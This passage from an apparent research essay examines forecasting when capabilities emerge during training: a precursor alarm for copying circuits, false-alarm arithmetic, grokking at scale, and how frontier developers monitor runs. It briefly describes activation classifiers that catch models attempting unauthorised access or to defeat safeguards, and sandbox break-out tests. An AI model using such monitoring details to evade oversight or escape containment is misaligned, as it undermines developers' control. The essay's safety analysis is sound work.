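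The ratio rule holds up better than the fixed delay but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed delay predicts an event between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the ratio predicts one between about 6,100 and 7,500. The ratio's range is nearly 1,400 steps wide, more than three-quarters of the spread among the original 30 runs. It therefore adds little in a setting that a developer has already run many times, and is useful mainly in new settings, where there are no past results to consult. Howe doesn't know why the fraction is about 84%, or whether it would hold for other abilities and network designs. He guesses that the circuit competes with other learnable patterns for the network's updates.

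### A language built to fool the alarm

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even in networks that never saw a repetition, and to cause false alarms there. It didn't, and the highest score in those ten runs was 0.061. The lack of false alarms was partly due to the language, in which the next word depends only on the current one, so looking at the previous word doesn't help the network unless passages repeat.

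He therefore invented another language, in which the next word also depends on the word before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. He predicted that his alarm would go off in this language even in networks that could not acquire the copying ability. He trained ten such networks, and the alarm went off in all of them, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The fix was to also require a slight improvement in copying at the same test. That improvement was not a reliable warning by itself either, since it gave a brief, premature alarm in two of the ten networks that did acquire the ability. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks trained on the new language or the ten trained on the old language without repetition. In the ten successful networks, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.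 Howe had written down this combination before he trained the networks.

This is the most instructive result in the study, because real text is closer to the second language. The next word in an English sentence nearly always depends on more than the current one, so a previous-token head would be useful for many purposes besides copying. The repaired alarm also needs a trace of the ability in the network's behaviour, so it no longer relies only on the network's internals. A forecaster using it has to know which behaviour to test for and have a graded score for it.

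### What public models can show

Howe examined saved checkpoints from three public families of language models to see whether the precursor also comes first in models he had not trained. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia for studying training, and OLMo and OLMo 2 are two generations of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

In all seven sets of models, the previous-token score rose before copying appeared. In the Pythia models, the score had reached 0.37 after about 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was almost absent at 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, copying was at 9.7 nats. In OLMo, the score was 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, when copying was still below the criterion, and copying passed the criterion by 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the score was 0.22 after 1 billion tokens, with no copying, and copying was present at the next checkpoint used, at 21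 billion. These checkpoints show the order but not the lead time, because copying appeared at an unknown point between two of them.

All five sets of Pythia models acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints. Howe takes this to mean that the training settings fix the timing, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies. Howe also says that public models offer only one run per setting, which is out of date, because *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine additional seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, including all three that Howe examined. The spacing of the checkpoints is the bigger obstacle to testing whether the settings fix the timing. Pythia checkpoints exist at steps 512 and 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that, so a run that learned to copy at step 550 would look the same as one that learned at step 950.

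For a more specific copying task, the seeds do differ by more than the spacing. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the ten seeds of each Pythia size a string of numbers followed by part of the same string, and recorded when each model first continued it correctly. Some models succeeded much later than others, and some of the smaller ones never did. Van der Wal and colleagues had found that the seeds mostly developed at the same pace, but they averaged accuracy over whole benchmarks, which can hide variation on a single question.

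*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the numbers experiment, concludes that nobody can predict when a given run will acquire an ability. Howe's result contradicts this for one ability, in networks that he tested every few dozen steps. But advance warning can easily disappear. In the Pythia run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, a previous-token head and a copying head both formed between two neighbouring checkpoints, so those checkpoints would have given no warning. When the researchers copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, the earlier model could do most of the task. This supports Howe's decision to watch attention heads, since the rest of what the model needed was already in place.

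### How far to trust the study

Howe works alone, lists no institution, and trained everything on one consumer graphics card. His paper, a preprint, covers one ability in two-layer networks that learned invented languages, and the first 30 runs were not blind.

He registered his predictions by saving them, with a date, in his own public code repository. An outside registry would have provided an independent record. Networks this small are quick to train, so either way readers have to trust that he had not already trained the scored networks when he fixed the rule. Another team could settle this with little compute by repeating the blind trials.

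His reporting counts in his favour because he lists the predictions that failed, including two tests that he designed to break his main rule and that did break it. He also reports that four of the conditions he had set in advance for abandoning a line of work were met. The ordering of the two heads agrees with other researchers' findings, but the exact numbers, such as 0.10, 975 and 1.19, have much less support outside his own networks.

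### What zero false alarms can prove

Howe calls his false-alarm rate certified because the repaired alarm stayed silent in all 33 negative runs that he created for the language models. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be nearly 9%. If it were 8.7%, the alarm would stay silent in each run with probability 0.913, and in all 33 with probability 0.913^33, or about 5%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

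Even these limits hold only if future runs resemble the ones tested. The original alarm did not go off in any of ten networks trained without repetition, which puts the upper limit on how often it goes off in such networks at 26%, but in the next language it went off in all ten.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most warnings can be false if the forecaster watches many abilities and few of them will appear. Suppose a developer watches 50 abilities during a training run, and 2 of them will appear. The alarms catch 90% of the abilities that appear and go off wrongly for 5% of the rest. On average, there will be 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true warnings and 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false ones, so more than half of the expected warnings are false. If the alarms err independently, the chance of at least one false warning is over 90%.

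| False-alarm rate | True warnings expected | False warnings expected | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 43% |
| 8.7% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 30% |

The bottom row uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with Howe's 33 runs without a warning. The shares also depend on how many of the 50 abilities will appear, which the developer doesn't know. If 10 were going to appear, a 5% false-alarm rate would give 9 true warnings and 2 false ones.

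Whether 2.4 false warnings are too many depends on the consequences of each one. Barez and colleagues describe a case where the consequences are clear, in which a developer wants to know whether a model will memorise a particular training passage. If the warning fails to predict memorisation, the developer trains a full model that leaks the passage. A false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, so the developer should accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. With a dangerous ability, a false alarm might interrupt a very expensive training run, and a developer who has already stopped twice for nothing may not stop a third time.

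## Checking whether the toy results carry over to language models

Howe's blind forecasts came from two-layer networks that read invented languages, and most other warning signals come from networks that learned a single arithmetic table. Anyone who wants to use these signals on a language model has to work out which findings depend on the toy setting.

### The case against transfer

Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on each sum in its training set 40,000 times, while developers train a language model on most of its text about once. Without repetition, the delay between memorization and generalization usually disappears.

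Developers also pretrain language models with different weight decay, and these models memorise a far smaller share of their training data than the addition network did. They may not go through a cleanup stage like the one in which weight decay removed the addition network's memorised answers.

A table of sums also has one rule behind it, which the researchers knew before they started, so they could define generalisation exactly and check their account of the network against every possible input. Nobody can write down such a rule for skills like persuading a stranger or finding a flaw in a program.

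The addition network also learns only addition, while pretraining a language model builds many abilities at once in the same weights. A signal measured across the whole network, such as the commutator defect, could respond to any of them.

Training a bigger network on the same table answers none of these objections. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic modulo 97. It memorised its examples by step 1,000 and generalised by step 100,000. They took this as a sign that grokking scales to large language models, but they scaled up only the network. The complete table for each operation still had fewer than 10,000 equations, and by the end of training, skipping the network's 16 middle layers barely reduced its accuracy.

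Barez and colleagues write that no current study shows that the numerical findings of grokking experiments carry over directly to large-scale pretraining.

### Whether grokking is worth explaining

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue more broadly that researchers spend a lot of effort explaining curiosities that hardly ever arise in practice. Their three examples are grokking; double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as networks grow; and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that would do just as well if trained alone. The papers that introduced these ideas had received 7,272 citations in total by June 2025.

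Their case against grokking is mostly about where it occurs. The delay before generalization shrinks as the dataset grows, and attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed. Researchers had produced it artificially on other kinds of data by starting the network with much larger weights than usual.

They also parodied the explanations they object to, using a measure that nobody believes makes networks generalise: the number of primes among a network's rounded weights. In a network that grokked, this count accurately tracked test performance without access to the test answers. The same method worked for double descent.

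That parody should worry anyone building an alarm for sudden capability gains. The prime count arguably meets Gu and colleagues' loose definition of a progress measure, but there is no reason to expect it to work on the next network.

Jeffares and van der Schaar want research on grokking to continue. They recommend cataloguing exactly when it occurs and sharing the code, so that each team doesn't have to rediscover it. They want researchers to say what use an explanation would have beyond the case it explains, and to compare it with rival explanations. They also ask for ordinary scientific practices, such as registering predictions in advance, publishing failures and replicating results. They argue that guesses about which research will be useful are noisy but better than chance, in reply to the objection that nobody can tell beforehand.

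Most of Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument is sound, and Howe's study does much of what they ask. But their argument concerns delayed generalisation, whereas developers worry that an ability could be forming while every test score stays flat. That could be common in language models even if grokking never happened in them. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves say one benefit of grokking research is that it suggests looking for better measures of the steady improvement underneath a surprising jump.

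### Hidden progress in models that read fresh text

Barak and colleagues trained their parity networks on new examples at every step and still found hidden progress, so it doesn't depend on repeated data. Several cases from language models are closer to what a developer would face.

The best-known example is the induction head, whose copying ability depends on a previous-token head. Barez and colleagues report that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, this circuit formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Olsson and colleagues measured the models' ability to use earlier text by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. Both losses depend on the model's general ability, so the difference mostly reflects how much it gains from having more earlier text. This difference changed abruptly while the circuit formed, but the overall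 loss showed only a small bump.

They also tested whether the previous-token head matters causally. They changed the attention calculation so that every position automatically carried information about the word before it, which is what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. The previous-token head is therefore a bottleneck, so it is better to watch than a structure that merely tends to appear early. Its presence doesn't guarantee that copying will follow, since Howe's alarm went off in ten networks that could not learn to copy.

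A second case comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, in which Angelica Chen and colleagues studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads came to link grammatically related words before the models improved on a test of grammar. When the researchers suppressed that attention pattern, the grammatical ability arrived later. The pattern looks like a good precursor, but it appeared during a sharp drop in the training loss, so someone watching only the loss would have noticed a change at the same time. Measuring the attention pattern also shows that the change concerned grammar.

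Fact learning is the closest match to the way the addition network builds its circuit before its score improves. According to Barez and colleagues, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that language models go through a long plateau before they acquire facts, and that its length depends on how often different people or things appear in the data. During the plateau, the models form attention circuits for recalling facts, and performance then improves rapidly. Unlike in the addition network, this happens without 40,000 repetitions of a fixed table.

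These cases address the objection about repeated data fairly well, and much of the objection about weight decay. The copying circuit has no memorised answers to clear away, because its plateau comes from needing two attention heads at once. The stage of the toy result least likely to carry over is therefore the one in which memorised answers mask an ability the model has already learned.

The objection about knowing the rule still holds, because researchers found the copying circuit, the grammatical attention and the recall circuits by studying abilities that people already understood well enough to test precisely. Only Howe's small networks show that anyone could have used such a precursor in time.

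### Sharp changes made of gradual ones

Some evidence from induction heads suggests that a sudden jump in a model's behaviour can come from circuits that formed gradually. Singh and colleagues (2024) found that, in controlled settings, many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions largely added up, and their total produced the sharp change in the model's behaviour.

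That helps early warning in one respect, because gradual changes leave more time to notice them. But choosing what to measure becomes harder. If ten heads are each improving slowly, no single head's progress shows that the jump is near, and an alarm tied to one of them could go off much too early or not at all. A forecaster would have to find most of the heads and combine their contributions before the ability exists, which is much harder than watching one head that every run needs. Barez and colleagues add that even researchers who know exactly when a jump occurred may find only gradual changes in every component they examine.

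Parts of a model can also change function during training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the heads carrying out an algorithm can be replaced by others while the algorithm persists, and that some induction heads later come to support a different form of learning from examples. A detector trained on one checkpoint also works less well on another, because the model's internal representations shift during training. So a monitor attached to one head might show a decline when the ability has only moved elsewhere. These problems were much smaller in the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which had one layer and learned one task.

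### Does the order of abilities carry over?

The cases so far do least to address the crowding objection, because each follows a single ability. A partial reply is that different models seem to gain abilities in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares when pairs of language models first pass a fixed score on about 100 tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.86. It was 0.89 for the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and 0.72 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion.

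By a standard approximation, two models with a correlation of 0.86 order roughly one pair of tasks in six differently. At 0.72, it is about one pair in four. That is still enough agreement to be useful, because if an easier ability has reliably appeared before a harder one in several earlier models, its appearance in a new model is a warning sign that the harder one may follow. Detecting this sign doesn't require looking inside the network.

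But the order in which models acquire abilities doesn't show when an ability will appear, and it includes only abilities that have already been tested in models that acquired them. It therefore can't help anticipate an ability that no model has yet shown. A similar order across models could also reflect little more than which tasks are easier or more common in the training text. In that case, it would not help predict whether a particular ability will appear gradually or suddenly.

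### Reports of grokking at larger scale

Several teams have reported grokking in language models since Jeffares and van der Schaar began collecting failed attempts to find it in realistic settings. These teams use the word to mean quite different things.

#### A mixture-of-experts model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each piece of text through only some of its components, called experts. The researchers counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low until the end of training. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

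Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised many passages, and mathematics and code required more memorised passages than other subjects. The scores did not all jump at once. Li and colleagues then grouped the training passages by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when its answers became consistently right, and paired training and test groups with similar content. In each pair they showed, the training loss levelled off and test accuracy rose sharply later, a pattern they call local grokking.

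The jump in accuracy is partly a result of how the questions were grouped. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer correctly for good at a particular checkpoint, the group's accuracy has to rise at that checkpoint. Memorisation is also a doubtful name for what they measured, as they partly acknowledge. The model reads its training text about once, so its loss on a passage can be low before it has read that passage, which is closer to generalisation. The lag on whole benchmarks is stronger evidence, but predicting web text and answering exam questions are different tasks, and a model could master them at different times without anything like grokking.

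Li and colleagues tracked the change by recording which experts each passage passed through. After the loss levelled off, similar passages took increasingly similar routes, and each passage's route became smoother from one layer to the next. Both measures had absolute correlations with benchmark accuracy of between 0.92 and 0.99, while their correlations with training loss were weaker and inconsistent. The measures are of interest for monitoring because they take almost no compute and need no test questions.

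However, Li and colleagues calculated those correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. A measure that tracks accuracy during the rise could replace an expensive benchmark, but these correlations don't show whether it changes before the rise begins. They are also based on at most ten checkpoints per subject, and any two quantities that move steadily in one direction during training will correlate strongly.

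#### An addition table inside ordinary text

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by putting toy tasks into real pretraining. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and mixed in two invented tasks. One was modular addition, with 100 randomly chosen vocabulary items in place of numbers so that nothing in ordinary text would help. They held out half of the 10,000 possible questions for testing. They varied the task's frequency across runs, from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

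Only the larger models grokked the addition task, and only when it appeared often enough. The runs lasted about 50,000 steps. At the highest frequency, a model saw about 50 million examples drawn from 5,000 training questions, or each question about 10,000 times. At the lowest frequency, it saw each question about once. The highest frequency therefore recreated the repeated training on a small set of questions used in the original experiments, while the lowest did not.

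The sceptics are right that repeating a small closed set of examples matters a great deal. But grokking still occurred when the model also trained on a vast amount of other text and formed other abilities in the same weights. Web text repeats a lot of material, so a frontier model could conceivably grok a narrow skill that appears in it often enough.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside the models. Earlier work on addition had led them to expect wave-like patterns, and they found these in the models that had clearly learned the task. Larger models, and those that saw the task more often, contained more of the patterns, whose presence correlated closely with test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had suggested roughly this use for small, fully understood networks. It worked here on the same task that the small networks had learned, and Huang and colleagues were not trying to forecast when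 test accuracy would rise.

Their explanation of why size matters bears directly on warnings. In a simplified model, they prove that a network learns features in order of usefulness, which is the feature's strength multiplied by how often its task appears. Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%, and within each task the features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The ninth feature of the common task has a usefulness of 0.99/81, or 0.0122. The first feature of the rare task has 0.01, and the tenth feature of the common task has 0.0099. A network with room for nine features learns only features of the common task, however long it trains, while a network with room for ten also learns the first feature of the rare task.

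In the smaller of Huang and colleagues' simplified networks, each example of the rare task moved the weights in the right direction, but the common examples that followed undid the change before the next rare one arrived. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those examples changed the weights less and small gains on the rare task accumulated. An experiment on the OLMo models fits this account. Huang and colleagues gave the models the same total number of examples of their second task, comparing two items, but in occasional bunches. The models learned the task less well when the gaps between bunches were longer.

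A small-scale trial run could therefore falsely reassure a developer. The small model might show neither the ability nor any precursor of it, because no progress toward it is accumulating, while the full-sized model trained on the same data acquires it. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test larger models, longer overtraining or extremely rare tasks.

#### A jump under reinforcement learning

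Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on puzzles based on an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. They wrote the puzzles in their own programming notation, so it could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Before this training, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

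Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed because the model produced none to reward. Sun and colleagues instead first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. That reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still very rare. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the skill carried over to puzzles it had not trained on.

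This is a plateau followed by a jump, but it isn't grokking as Power and colleagues described it, because the model didn't fit its training problems early, and its reward on them stayed flat too. Nouha Dziri, a co-author of the paper, led an earlier study that Jeffares and van der Schaar cite as a failure to find grokking in realistic conditions. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of training and different meanings of "grokking".

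A jump like this may come with ordinary warning signs. Each training step included 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts, so a 0.5% success rate would mean about four complete solutions per step. If successes led to more successes, that count could double several times before the rise was visible on a chart running from 0 to 100%. Someone who logged the raw counts, or plotted them on a logarithmic axis, might notice it earlier. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovered the key strategy, and a single lucky discovery would give much less warning. Their success curve alone can't show whether anything was building up inside the network during those 450 steps.

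Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the sceptics' objections. Sun and colleagues used 742 training problems, so at 48 problems per step a model would go through the whole set about every 15 steps. This is much closer than pretraining is to a grokking experiment, where a model trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

### What might transfer

Exact numbers almost certainly don't. The copying circuit forms at very different points even in ordinary language models. Olsson and colleagues saw it between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while Howe's checks on public models place it between about 1 and 2 billion in Pythia and between 8 and 12 billion in the first OLMo. Aoyama and colleagues' formula helps explain why. It gives the number of steps, and multiplying by batch size and context size turns that into tokens:

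tokens until induction heads form = constant × batch size^0.63 × context size^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the steps needed for the circuit to form but raises the tokens needed by about 55%. A batch size chosen to use chips efficiently can shift when the ability appears by billions of tokens. If the timing of one well-studied circuit varies that much, there is no reason to expect the addition network's 8,000-step plateau or Howe's 1.19 ratio to hold in a frontier model.

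Some measures have a better record, and most of these are tied to a particular mechanism. The previous-token score rose before copying in every public model family that Howe checked, and the wave-like patterns of modular addition were recognisable in OLMo models trained on ordinary text. Both measures carried over because the larger model built the same mechanism as the small one. However, networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms, as Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks show. Measures of the whole network don't need the mechanisms to match, but they have the crowding problem.

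Looking for precursors is the method with the widest support. Researchers identify the parts an ability needs, find out which forms first, and check on new runs that the order holds. They have found such parts for copying, grammar and the recall of facts, and for copying and grammar they showed by intervention that the part affects when the ability appears. However, the method requires knowing what the parts are. Copying has two, but for an ability such as planning a cyberattack, nobody knows the parts or whether a short list of them exists. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that some abilities may depend on many small contributions with no obvious first one.

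Hidden progress is the toy finding most likely to carry over to language models, though it is also the least useful in practice. A flat test score doesn't prove that no capability is forming, but it gives no reason to expect a jump either, because a model in which nothing is forming would also have a flat score. In Huang and colleagues' simplified networks, the smallest ones briefly showed a trace of the rare task after each burst of examples and then lost it, and this repeated for the whole run.

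## Monitoring a frontier training run for a dangerous capability

Companies that train frontier models already look for dangerous abilities during training, mostly by testing what the model can do. In published frameworks, they list the abilities that concern them, set a threshold for each, and commit to certain safeguards once a model reaches it. A precursor alarm would have to work alongside these tests, and it would help only if it went off before they detected the ability and left time to respond.

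### When developers test, and what a crossing triggers

OpenAI works from its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The governance framework sorts abilities into three tiers each for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

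Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies for these abilities. A low score can help rule out a tier. Because a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached that tier, the company also consults human experts and commissions more expensive outside tests. It treats a single round of elicitation (using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do) as a lower bound, because someone may later get more out of the same model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

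Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop training. Under the governance framework, OpenAI holds back a model until its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Its newer documents also cover the training stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it aspires to turn this documentation into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

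OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, they include an alert system that can pause a run automatically, and tests in which checkpoints from frontier runs try to break out of the company's own sandboxes.

Confirming that a model has crossed a capability threshold can take weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks,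 partly because of an earlier security incident. Its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

Other developers tie their tests to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, reorganised the policy around published Risk Reports and safety roadmaps. It also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever safeguards fall short, and no longer commits the company to pausing when it lacks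 a significant lead over a competitor. An early warning would therefore inform Anthropic's judgement but would not force it to pause.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions rely on "alert thresholds", test scores set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. These thresholds serve the same purpose as a precursor alarm but are based on the model's behaviour.

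The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for light tests at trigger points during development and a full assessment before release. Signatories choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or stage of development. The code also asks them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the code does not require signatories to examine a network's internals to make it.

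None of these frameworks makes a decision depend on an internal precursor.

### What OpenAI measures and has published

OpenAI does monitor its models' internal activity during training, but for a different purpose. Its August post describes activation classifiers that check this activity at every token the model produces. When a classifier finds something concerning, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

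These classifiers look for signs that a model is misbehaving now. A model can't misuse an ability it doesn't have, so a classifier for hacking would normally go off after the model had learned to hack. But the system shows that a developer can read a frontier model's internals continuously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads and includes the investigators as well as the classifiers.

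In November 2026 OpenAI published something that sounds closer to a progress measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track log-perplexity, which is another name for the pre-training loss on held-out data. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he released the company's own figures, which had been secret. OpenAI measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that came with them:

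| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right next token | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further major abilities, not yet known |

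The middle column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, e raised to the power of minus the loss, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms. It rises from 37% to 50% without a sudden jump, while the abilities in the right column seem to appear separately.

These figures are internal to the company, but they measure how well the network predicts text, not a mechanism inside it. A developer can probably forecast when a run will reach 0.70, because the loss falls fairly smoothly, but that forecast doesn't show which ability will appear at that level. Pachocki admits that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Howe's precursor alarm does identify the ability, but it covers only one, which researchers already understood.

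The figures also leave out everything that happens after pre-training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason at length. A developer who relied on perplexity would have expected little change. The comparison may also be unfair, because OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the held-out data set is small.

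Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with the same tokens, and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, as quoted by thezvi, said this was close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models have similar abilities after similar further training, that would support Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform about equally well. If they don't, a shared limit on perplexity would allow one company to have more dangerous models than another.

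Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's two leaders then proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. They didn't specify who would enforce this, and outsiders can't verify the published figures. The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to forecast a particular ability. It handles abilities nobody is testing for by slowing down all abilities, including harmless ones.

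OpenAI's other measurements from that month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), cover the effect of its coding agents on research, including how much the company uses agents, how researchers divide their time and how many lines of code they change. These figures reflect abilities the agents already have.

### A hypothetical warning on day 50

Suppose that a dangerous ability has a known precursor, that the precursor crosses its alarm threshold on day 50 of a frontier run, and that training proceeds at a steady pace. Suppose also that Howe's ratio rule, which he tested blind on small copying networks, holds for this ability. The ability should then emerge at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, or between day 55.5 and day 68. His median ratio of 1.19 gives day 59.5.

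That is 5.5 to 18 days of notice, and the developer uses up some of it before acting. The precursor might cross its threshold just after a reading and go unnoticed until the next one. Then people have to decide whether to pause. Once they pause, the network stops changing, so everything else can take as long as it needs.

| Time between readings | Time to decide on a pause | Notice left if the event is due on day 55.5 | On day 59.5 | On day 68 |
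|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 minutes | 4.5 days | 8.5 days | 17 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | 1.5 days | 5.5 days | 14 days |
| 7 days | 3 days | 4.5 days too late | half a day too late | 8 days |
| 1 day | 25 days | 20.5 days too late | 16.5 days too late | 8 days too late |

The table assumes the worst possible timing of the readings. The 30 minutes come from OpenAI's rule for security alerts, and the 25 days from its deliberation over Astra. A developer that insists on certainty before it pauses gets no useful notice from this alarm, even with daily readings. One that pauses first and investigates afterwards gets useful notice in every case, provided it reads the precursor daily.

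Infrequent readings also make the forecast less certain. If a developer takes weekly readings and the one on day 50 is the first to show the precursor above its threshold, the crossing could have happened just after the reading on day 43. The event could then have come as early as day 47.7 (43 × 1.11). To be sure that the alarm goes off before the ability arrives, a developer at day 50 needs readings less than five days apart. Howe took readings every few dozen steps, an interval of less than 1% of the steps leading up to the event.

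The schedule is much tighter early in a run because the notice an alarm gives is proportional to the time already elapsed. An alarm on day 10 would give between 1.1 and 3.6 days of notice, so weekly readings would be too infrequent.

Compared with testing on a schedule set by compute, though, even this short warning looks good. Suppose the developer last tested for the ability on day 40 and compute grows steadily. An early version of OpenAI's policy called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, as the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* describes. Applied within a single run and ignoring better algorithms, the three intervals that developers have used work out as follows:

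| Test after compute grows by | Next test | Delay after the ability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | day 80 | 12 to 24.5 days |
| 4 times | day 160 | 92 to 104.5 days |
| 6 times | day 240 | 172 to 184.5 days |

Most runs would end before the later dates, and pre-release tests would then find the ability. Developers also run many more tests than their policies require. But Howe's rule places the event in a range that covers only a 36% increase in compute after the alarm, and that whole range fits easily between two tests at successive doublings of compute.

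The best use of an alarm may therefore be to decide when to run the ordinary tests. A developer who can't test for hacking every day could do so from day 55 to day 68, which takes 14 tests instead of the 68 needed for daily testing from the start. If the forecast is wrong, the developer has wasted two weeks of tests.

That matters because of false alarms. In the earlier calculation, with 50 watched abilities and a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer could expect about 2.4 false warnings in one run. If each caused a two-week pause like the one OpenAI took in August, they would add about 34 days to a 68-day run. Pausing also sets a company back against its rivals. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained about this because it could not tell whether other laboratories were holding themselves to comparable standards. If the developer instead responded to each warning with two weeks of daily tests,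 the same false warnings would require about 34 extra rounds of tests, and training would continue.

### Why nobody can build this alarm yet

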